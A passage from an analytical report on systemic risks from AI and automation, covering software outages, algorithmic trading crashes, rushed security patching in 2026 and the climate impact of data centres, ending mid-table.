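The file contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read the 21st item beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

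CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company now releases such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the machines first, only about 80,000 computers might have crashed before someone noticed the problem. Falcon uses machine learning to detect threats, but CrowdStrike describes the rules in the faulty file as "separate and distinct" from its AI. The case is therefore an analogy for what a bad update to a widely used AI model could do.

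Machine learning played a larger part in the 18 November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. A file lists the features of each request that the model uses. To keep up with new bots, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

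At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file then began returning duplicate entries, which pushed the file past a limit of 200 features. On Cloudflare's newer system, the software that routes traffic crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older system kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people.

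Engineers were updating the database in stages, so for a while the network received a mixture of good and bad files. Websites recovered and then failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

Machine learning was a fairly small contributing cause of this outage. The file existed only to serve the model, and Cloudflare sent it everywhere so quickly to keep the model current. But a wrong prediction by the model did not cause the outage, and a conventional program that relied on the same file could have failed in the same way.

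### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare distributed their faulty files faster than people could check them. In financial markets, programs also react to each other at that speed. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in a joint report that September:

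1. At 14:32 New York time, with prices already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of them and soon began selling them again.
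3. These programs traded rapidly with each other. In 14 seconds they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up with only about 200 more than before.
4. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
5. At 14:45:28, after the price had dropped more than 5% in under five minutes, an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover.

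The program was dangerous because it used trading volume as a proxy for demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000 a minute, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived.

Trading in individual shares suffered a common-mode failure. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved sharply. Each pause was prudent on its own, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the futures market, including on the day of the crash. He wanted to make a profit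 and was not trying to cause a collapse, and economists dispute how much he contributed to it.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC found that a technician had failed to install new code on one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old program, which was still on the eighth server. A change made years earlier had stopped the old program from recognising when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. When staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, the old program started running on all eight.

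Both cases involved programs that followed simple rules, so they show how quickly automated reactions can do damage, but not whether learning systems would react the same way.

Trading halts break the loop because they leave programs with no new prices or volumes to react to, and they give people time to look for the cause and decide whether to buy. US exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, and they pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China abandoned a new market-wide halt after four days because investors appeared to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. A halt would not have fixed Knight's servers, which would have resumed sending orders as soon as trading reopened. Many services outside finance cannot stop for five minutes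 without causing harm.

### Would AI traders act alike?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and respond similarly to stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI in a November 2024 report.

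These are warnings about the future. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of the AI uses reported by British financial firms involved fully autonomous decisions. But the three most common model providers already accounted for 44% of those that firms named.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a classic test of herding with language models as the traders. Each trader received private information about an asset and could see what earlier traders had done. The models mostly relied on their own information and copied others less often than people did, although telling them to maximise profit could make them herd. This is reassuring about imitation, but models can also act alike without copying each other. A thousand copies of one model might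 all sell at once after reading the same alarming news.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained simulated traders by trial and error. Although the traders could not communicate, they learned to hold back from competing, which earned them higher profits. In some conditions this happened only because the learning method had given them all the same bias. Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, so we cannot use these results to estimate how likely an AI-driven crash is. Even a severe crash would become a national disaster only if it stopped payments or credit long enough for people to go without essentials.

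### Risks from interacting agents

The problem extends beyond trading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among AI agents into three kinds: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The Flash Crash involved two of the paper's seven risk factors: network effects, through which a small change spreads widely, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents that keep adapting to each other never settle down.

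Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, concentrate on harms that could affect a large part of society. They look for emergent behaviour, which is system-wide behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody could deduce by examining each agent alone. In one of their two scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market move as a herd and make prices volatile. In the other, welfare service agents that share information about people could end up running a social scoring system that nobody designed.

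Testing each agent separately would not reveal such failures, nor would it reveal that two traffic controllers will overload the same server. Darius and colleagues describe their method as exploratory, and their scenarios identify possible failures but not how likely they are.

### When sharing one system is safer

Ten organisations that share a system can spend far more on testing it than any of them could alone, and fixing a fault once fixes it for all of them. Suppose sharing cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.2%. Whether the ten services are safer depends on how quickly harm grows with the number that fail together. In the last column of the table, harm is assumed to grow with the square of that number, so losing all ten is a hundred times as bad as losing one.

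| | Average number of services down | Average harm if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems, each down 1% of the time | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| One shared system, down 0.2% of the time | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| One shared system, down 0.1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If harm simply adds up, sharing is better as soon as the shared system is more reliable than the separate ones. If it grows with the square, the shared system has to be about nine times as reliable. Harm probably adds up for spelling checkers, but it probably doesn't for hospitals, which cope with a failure by sending patients to one another. (Insurers face a similar problem when many customers claim at once.)

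Evidence of correlated errors strengthens the case for sharing a model in one respect: if different models tend to make the same mistakes, an organisation gains little by choosing a worse one for variety. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Chen also found that combinations of models rarely beat the best model on tasks with checkable answers.

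Variety is more useful against outages and faulty updates, because two companies seldom release the same broken file on the same day. It also helps when the alternative works differently. Ghanem argues that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs can catch the kinds of flaw they cover without sharing a language model's blind spots. Ten services could therefore use the same well-tested model, install its updates on different days and keep a simpler program or a paper procedure in reserve. However, when an update closes a security hole, staggering it leaves the last services to install it exposed for longer.

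## How AI speeds up change beyond what can be tested

AI has made it much quicker to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker do something the owner has not allowed, such as taking control of a server. But organisations still need time to test each patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), and a patch they install in a hurry can break the system it should protect.

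Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys reported in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, roughly eight times the 170 or so fixed a year earlier. Another security company, VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them.

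Although that is only about 1.4%, organisations cannot safely skip most patches, because they cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Some flaws may also have gone unused because people patched them in time.

### Why organisations hurry

In April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. Forlini noted that by October, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

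Attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws. They can also learn from the patches, because comparing a program's old and new versions reveals what changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Google warned in November that attackers were using AI to scan software updates, identify the flaw each one fixed and build an attack, all without human involvement. In June, a witness had told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers were already using AI to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities before organisations could apply the patches.

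This changes how long it makes sense to test. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage if a bank installs it at once, and each day of testing halves that chance. Each day of delay also gives attackers a chance to break in, 0.1% if they are slow and 0.6% if they are fast. The table shows the sum of the two risks for each type of attacker, assuming a break-in and an outage cost the bank the same.

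| Days of testing | Risk of an outage | Total risk with slow attackers | Total risk with fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.70% | 1.70% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.55% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.53% | 2.53% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.56% | 3.06% |

The bank should test each patch for four days if attackers are slow, but for only one day if they are fast. The shorter test makes each patch eight times as likely to cause an outage. An outage after a hurried patch does not prove that the bank was careless, because it may have made the best choice available. If a break-in would do more harm than an outage, the bank has reason to test even less.

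Yuval Itzchakov, who runs a company that sells automated security testing, told Khaleej Times that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), had warned in September 2025 that organisations could not patch flaws as fast as AI could find them. Much technology is outdated or unsupported, or has nobody available to patch it, he said in SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*.

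### How small risks add up

Even if each patch is as safe as before, a larger number of them makes an outage more likely. If each patch independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance that at least one of n patches does so is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 60 patches this is about 6%, and for 1,200 it is about 70%. The 0.1% figure is invented, so the calculation illustrates how the risk grows, not how large it is for any real organisation.

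The assumption that patches fail independently is crude. Microsoft delivers many fixes in a single update, so they may all work or all fail together, and few organisations run every product that Microsoft patches. Both facts make the 70% estimate too high. However, two patches that work separately may clash when installed together. Sixty patches form 1,770 possible pairs, and 1,200 patches form 719,400. If one pair in a million clashed badly, the chance of an outage from clashes alone would rise from about 0.2% with 60 patches to about 51% with 1,200.

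Overworked staff may also test each patch less thoroughly. If that doubled each patch's chance of failure to 0.2%, the chance of at least one outage from 1,200 patches would be 91%. Outages at different organisations are also not independent, because many organisations install the same patch on the same day. A bad patch can make them fail at the same time, which is called a common-mode failure, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

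### The bank outage of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments and left some customers unable to log in. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026), complaints about Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Capital One and U.S. Bancorp also rose that day. The rise made it look as though much of the banking system had failed.

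The JPMorgan outage was probably a single failure. The Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reported JPMorgan's statement that other banks could have had delays only in transactions involving its systems. Bank of America said it was operating normally, and the payment network Zelle said it had no outage. JPMorgan's customers kept access to their money, and the bank was processing transactions normally by the evening.

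JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", but a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches had contributed to the bank outages and to one at the NSA. The *Washington Sun* similarly reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that AI had found the flaws and the rush of fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

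Reuters could not verify the *Sun*'s report, which relied on three unnamed people, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Warner's office may have learned of the link from the same private conversations, so the two claims should not count as independent confirmation.

These accounts can all be true, because a hurried patch can introduce a bug. Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026) said that a software release had introduced this one, but banks release software for many reasons besides security. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called the outage "an isolated incident", although his agency planned to examine it in depth. For now, AI-driven patching is a plausible but unproven cause of the bank outage.

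### The NSA outage of 17 November

The evidence of a link to AI is better for the outage that hit NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, the next day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly blamed the outage on patches for the PHP vulnerability that AI had helped to find. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) noted that this was the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

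The NSA blamed the outage on routine maintenance and said that its most important capabilities kept working. Installing patches is a form of maintenance, so this explanation may be consistent with Clayton's. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the work was urgent. If the NSA planned the work long in advance and tested it fully, the outage is a poor example of AI speeding up change.

Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, so he was in a good position to know. He also had a reason to favour this explanation, since an outage caused by repairs would embarrass the administration less than one caused by neglect. According to Mother Jones, the administration was presenting the troubles as a sign that America was "leading the effort to harden its digital infrastructure".

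Someone might have found the PHP flaw without AI, but probably later, and with fewer other urgent repairs to make at the same time. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by exposing a flaw that people then rushed to fix.

It is also unclear how much the NSA needed to hurry. NSANet has no connection to the public internet, so an outside attacker would have needed another way in. An organisation that treats every patch as equally urgent runs the risk of a rushed repair even where an attack is unlikely.

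Clayton told Fox Business that some upgraded systems were not coming back as expected, in some cases because of a fault in how one system handed work over to another. Testing each system separately would miss this kind of fault.

### The FAA ground stop of 13 November

Far more is known about the outage that stopped all departures across the United States for about four and a half hours on Friday 13 November. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reported in detail:

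1. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's communications network, tried to install a new router (a device that directs data through a network) in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed and suspended the work.
2. He tried again on 13 November. He did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which was preventing the router from configuring itself properly.
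3. He eventually forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.
4. The flood spread through the network and made communications and data unstable at the centres that direct aircraft between airports.

Connection attempts arrived at a rate of 1,000 every four to five seconds, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, and the trouble affected 17 of the 22 centres. Aircraft already in the air landed safely.

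L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it wrongly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that he asked the department's inspector general to investigate and accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. None of these explanations involves AI.

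People had suspected SMART, an AI tool that predicts air traffic and recommends schedules, because the FAA had extended it nationwide only three days earlier. Two dozen House Democrats complained that they had seen no substantive proof that anyone had properly validated it. However, CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reported that their letter blamed the ground stop on a telecommunications problem. SMART does not control aircraft, and Duffy said it had played no part.

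The ground stop shows that people can cause a nationwide failure without AI by forcing through a change they don't understand. L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026), but a single failure stopped departures across the country.

The FAA had also received a warning in November 2009, when a router problem disrupted its network without grounding flights nationwide. That incident led to new procedures for making changes safely, but Bedford told Congress that he did not think the procedures had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. The procedures will be important because more than 3,600 routers are due for replacement.

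### Did the outages have a common cause?

Microsoft's email service had failed the day before the ground stop, and Apple's online services failed on the same day as NSANet. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time were "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared cause, such as a supplier, an update or AI.

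Six failures in a week are improbable only if failures are normally rare. If major outages occur independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 1 in 1,700. If the average is three, the chance is about 8%, and such a week is almost certain to occur at least once in a year. Marlin did not say how many outages are normal. People also pay more attention to outages after a dramatic one, so the count for that week may include some that would normally go unnoticed, such as a fault at United Airlines that delayed about 150 flights.

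Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. This fits his view that many of them came from organisations upgrading old systems. Pressure to patch could still be a common cause, raising the number of outages everywhere without any outage causing another. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the incidents completely unrelated but also said that patches sometimes cause short-term disruption.

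But the pressure to patch cannot explain all six of the week's failures. A hardware upgrade caused the ground stop, and the defect behind Microsoft's outage dated from July. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, thought it very unlikely that all six had a single cause, but said nobody could yet rule that out.

Staff cuts are another possible shared cause. Cyprus Mail reported that the FAA had lost staff in government job cuts and that Microsoft had offered buyouts to a quarter of its workforce a month before its outage. United said in 2025 that AI had helped it cut management jobs by 4%. There is no evidence that these cuts caused the outages, but an organisation that loses experienced staff has fewer people to test patches just as the number of patches rises.

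### Is this a passing cost of repairing old software?

Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Forlini that he expects discoveries to rise to a peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. On this view, the harm from hurried patches should be weighed against the break-ins they prevent, which are hard to count because they never happen.

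His forecast is reasonable if AI is mainly working through a fixed stock of old mistakes. Suppose existing software contains 10,000 unknown flaws and AI finds a tenth of the remainder each month. It would find 1,000 in the first month but only about 280 a month a year later. If programmers also added 300 new flaws every month, discoveries would level off at about 300 a month instead of falling towards zero. A model that could find a larger share of the remaining flaws would cause another peak.

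There is too little data to say which case is closer to the truth. The figures for Microsoft were slightly lower in November than in October, but two months are too few to show a trend, and the figures may not count the same things. Mother Jones saw little sign of a slowdown and pointed to a newly announced critical flaw affecting Java, a widely used programming language. Even if the total falls, repairs could take much longer at organisations with the unsupported systems that Joyce described.

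The outages at JPMorgan and the NSA were brief and left essential functions working. A more dangerous case would begin with attackers exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals, utilities and banks all use. Those organisations might all have to install the same barely tested patch within hours. If the patch broke their systems, removing it could restore the flaw, so they would have to choose between staying offline and risking attack. The outage would become a national disaster if it lasted longer than cash, paper records and manual controls could keep essential services running.

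## How AI could worsen climate change and environmental damage

Carbon dioxide (CO₂) warms the planet for centuries after it is emitted, whereas most outages end within hours or days. AI could add to this warming in three ways. Companies use energy to build and run data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI depends on. People use AI in activities that raise or lower emissions, such as drilling for oil or heating offices. AI could also speed up economic growth, and a larger economy tends to use more energy.

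### Electricity and emissions from data centres

Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy. It estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billион kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported in 2026 that consumption grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, and by 50% in data centres that specialise in AI.

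The International Energy Agency's (IEA) projection of data centre electricity demand in 2030 has changed little since April 2025, when it was 945 TWh. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) compared that with Japan's total electricity consumption. The IEA raised the figure to 950 TWh in 2026, then to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* that November, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Spending on AI has risen much faster than these projections, but shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections limit how quickly companies can build data centres.

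Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2024, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. In a new outlook, data-centre emissions rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If electricity use doubles over the same period, a 70% rise means that emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%. Emissions per kilowatt-hour differ widely between countries. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reported that in 2030 coal is expected to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres and gas about 60% in the United States, while renewables are expected to supply nearly 70% of the electricity for data centres in the European Union.

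These totals overstate AI's share because they include data centres that store photographs and process payments, but they leave out backup generators and the energy needed to make the hardware. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that manufacturing will account for a growing share of the footprint as electricity gets cleaner. They found the full footprint hard to measure because companies disclose little and the technology changes quickly. Google reported that its emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more purchases of renewable power.

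### How much warming data centres would cause

Suppose data centres use 945 TWh a year and each kilowatt-hour releases 0.4 kg of CO₂, slightly less than the 0.43 kg implied by the IEA's figures for 2024. Annual emissions would be:

945 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 378 billion kg, or about 0.38 billion tonnes

Over 25 years this comes to about 9.5 billion tonnes. Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of CO₂ that people have emitted. In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so the extra warming would be:

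0.0095 trillion tonnes × 0.45°C = about 0.004°C

At the IPCC's likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C per trillion tonnes of CO2, data centres would cause between 0.003°C and 0.006°C of warming. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reported that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C this century. Government policy matters far more than data centres. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, the IEA's outlook leads to about 2.5°C by 2100 if countries follow through on the policies they have firmly developed, and about 2.9°C if they go no further than those in place by August 2026. That 0.4°C difference is about a hundred times the warming from data centres.

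Faster growth in computing would not change this much. IEA staff wrote in RiEnergia, an energy magazine, that data-centre emissions could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035 if people adopt AI rapidly. Twenty-five years at that level would add about 0.006°C. In a far more extreme case, data centres might double their electricity use every five years from 2030 to 2055 without getting any cleaner. They would end up using more electricity than the whole world used in 2024, but their emissions over the period would add only about 0.04°C. (Waste heat would become a problem only if growth continued far beyond that.)

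Direct emissions from data centres at this level cannot cause a climate catastrophe by themselves, although they could make one very slightly worse. Data centres still have good reason to cut their emissions like everyone else, since any source looks small if we divide the world's total finely enough. They are also among the few sectors in which the IEA expects emissions to rise until 2030.

AI's indirect effects would have to be large to raise global emissions much. The world emitted about 35 billion tonnes of CO₂ from burning fuel in 2024.

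| Extra emissions each year, as a share of that total | Extra warming after 25 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004°C |
| 5% | 0.02°C |
| 25% | 0.1°C |
| 100% | 0.4°C |

To warm the planet by half a degree over 75 years, AI would have to add about 15 billion tonnes of emissions a year, more than 40% of what the world now emits annually by burning fuel.

### AI in oil and gas extraction

Oil companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, decide where to drill and predict when equipment will fail. This can make extraction cheaper, and cheaper oil encourages people to burn more of it.

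In 2019, ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it raise production in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region in Texas and New Mexico, by the equivalent of up to 50,000 barrels a day. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO₂, so that much extra oil would emit about 7 million tonnes a year. The production figure was a company's forecast for a partnership it was promoting, and not all of the tools involved were AI. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers. Even if none did, raising the world's emissions by 5% would take about 240 projects of this size.

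AI's effect on oil and gas extraction is hard to establish. An expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues said outsiders see little beyond promotional videos and the occasional report based on interviews, because so much of the information is proprietary. AI can also reduce the industry's emissions by detecting leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, so crews can repair them sooner. For AI-assisted extraction to matter to the climate on a global scale, it would have to make oil and gas so cheap that they delayed the switch to cleaner alternatives for decades.

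### Fossil-fuel plants that stay open

Data centres can also prolong the use of fossil fuels by giving power companies a reason to keep old plants open. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reported that coal use had risen in the United States, partly because gas was more expensive and the Trump administration had pushed to delay coal plant closures to meet demand from data centres. The IEA still expected coal use to fall again if planned closures went ahead.

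A one-gigawatt coal plant that runs 60% of the time emits about 5 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. Keeping a hundred such plants open for an extra ten years would add about 0.002°C of warming. New plants may matter more because they can run for decades. *Data center emissions may rise 70% by 2030*, a UA.News article relaying a *Guardian* report, put planned US gas capacity linked to data centres at about 180 gigawatts. If companies built all of it and ran it 60% of the time for 40 years, it would add about 0.007°C.

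Some data centres plan to generate gas power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, but developers probably won't build all of the planned capacity. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of these US projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. We cannot simply add these plants' emissions to the earlier estimate for data centres, because that estimate already covers much of the same electricity. Grid delays add emissions beyond the estimate only if they make the electricity dirtier than the electricity it was based on, or if the plants keep supplying other customers after the data centres no longer need them.

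### The rebound effect

More efficient AI may not use less energy in total. The IEA says energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But generating video, long reasoning and running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as generating simple text.

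Energy consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the energy needed for each task fell to a tenth over the same period, the number of tasks must have grown about fifteenfold. Only part of that growth would be a rebound effect, because some of it would have happened anyway as the models became more useful.

The same effect can reduce the savings from AI in other industries. Suppose a delivery company installs software that cuts the fuel for each trip by 10%. If cheaper trips lead customers to order 6% more deliveries, total fuel use falls by only 4.6% (0.90 × 1.06 = 0.954), so the rebound cancels more than half the saving. At about 11% more deliveries the saving disappears, and beyond that the software increases fuel use, which economists call backfire.

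Schön and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to use efficiency gains to expand production, build larger models and enter new markets than to reduce their resource use. This is plausible for a fast-growing industry with many unmet demands, but less so for office heating, since few people want a warmer office just because heating is cheaper. For rebound to cause large-scale warming, backfire would have to be common in the industries that emit the most.

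### Faster economic growth

The IEA estimates that an economic boost from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% compared with a world without that boost. If emissions rose in proportion and stayed that much higher for 25 years, they would add about 0.004°C to 0.016°C of warming. The estimated effect is modest because the agency expects most of the growth in rich countries and in knowledge-based services, which use relatively little energy per dollar earned.

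Much faster economic growth could raise emissions substantially. Suppose the world now emits 35 billion tonnes a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 3% annually. With 3% economic growth, total emissions barely change. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up growth and nothing else changes.

| Economic growth a year | Size of the economy after 25 years, compared with today | Emissions in that year, billion tonnes | Extra warming by then, compared with 3% growth |
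|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1 times | 34 | none |
| 5% | 3.4 times | 55 | 0.1°C |
| 10% | 10.8 times | 177 | 0.6°C |

If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, it would contribute seriously to climate change. This assumes that the world would burn about five times as much fossil fuel as it does now, and that emissions per unit of output would keep falling by only 3% a year. They would have to fall by about 9% a year to hold total emissions steady. An AI that could multiply production elevenfold could presumably also help build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

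The IEA concludes that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than an AI-driven boost to growth does. This holds for the modest boost it modelled, but may not hold for an economy that grows at 10% a year. The effect of such rapid growth on the climate would depend mainly on whether clean energy could expand as quickly as production.

### How much AI could save

In 2025, the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about four times what it then expected data centres to emit that year. It counted savings such as these:

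- Cement makers can improve energy efficiency by more than 2% with a better mix of fuels.
- Drivers and transport companies can gain 5% to 10% from better routes and driving habits.
- Buildings with modern controls can save about 10% of their energy by adjusting heating and cooling.

The estimate does not include scientific breakthroughs, so it could prove too low. But it assumes that companies overcome shortages of data, equipment and skilled staff, and the IEA warned that nothing under way at the time would ensure this. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains and buses. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quoted the agency as saying that the possible savings were much larger than data-centre emissions but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

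Progress has been slow since then. In a survey of energy companies, the IEA found that a shortage of digital skills was the biggest obstacle to adopting AI. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reported that open-data policies covered only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, although energy-saving software needs such data.

Some published estimates are much higher. *Green and Intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) puts the possible saving at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, food and cars alone. It assumes that AI will help new low-carbon products spread, as well as make existing systems more efficient. That is a bolder assumption, because people may not switch to electric cars or beef substitutes just because AI has improved them.

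The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the net effect in 2035. Data centres add about 350 million tonnes of emissions, and faster growth adds between 350 million and 1.4 billion if emissions rise in line with energy demand. Savings subtract between zero and 1.4 billion. The total could be anything from a cut of 700 million tonnes to an increase of 1.75 billion, or −2% to +5% of current emissions from burning fuel. Both extremes are unlikely, because the wide adoption needed for the largest savings would probably also produce the fastest growth. Even the worst case, sustained for 25 years, would add only about 0.02°C of warming.

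### An assessment of systemic environmental risk

Counting carbon emissions leaves out damage to soil, water and wildlife, as well as harm from the way AI changes an industry. Schön and colleagues examined this second kind of harm in December 2025 for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, with funding from the federal research ministry. They define systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms that arise less from AI's own use of resources than from its role in society and industry, and that can spread between sectors and become irreversible.

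Their main method was a narrative literature review, meaning they chose and combined relevant works without a fixed protocol. They searched two academic databases between June and August 2025, followed citations from one work to another, and added reports from outside academic journals. They also interviewed six experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, two for each case study: farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management.

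They organise the risks into three levels:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
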